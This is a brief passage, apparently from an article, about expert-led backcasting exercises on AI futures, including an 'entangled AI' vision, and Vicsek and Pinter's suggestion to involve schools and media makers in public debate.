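So far, though, most backcasting has involved experts. In one exercise, AI specialists came up with "entangled AI", a vision of AI closely tied to well-being, nature and justice. Vicsek and Pinter think such ideas will do little for public debate unless they reach people outside the workshop, and they suggest working with schools and with people who make films and other media.
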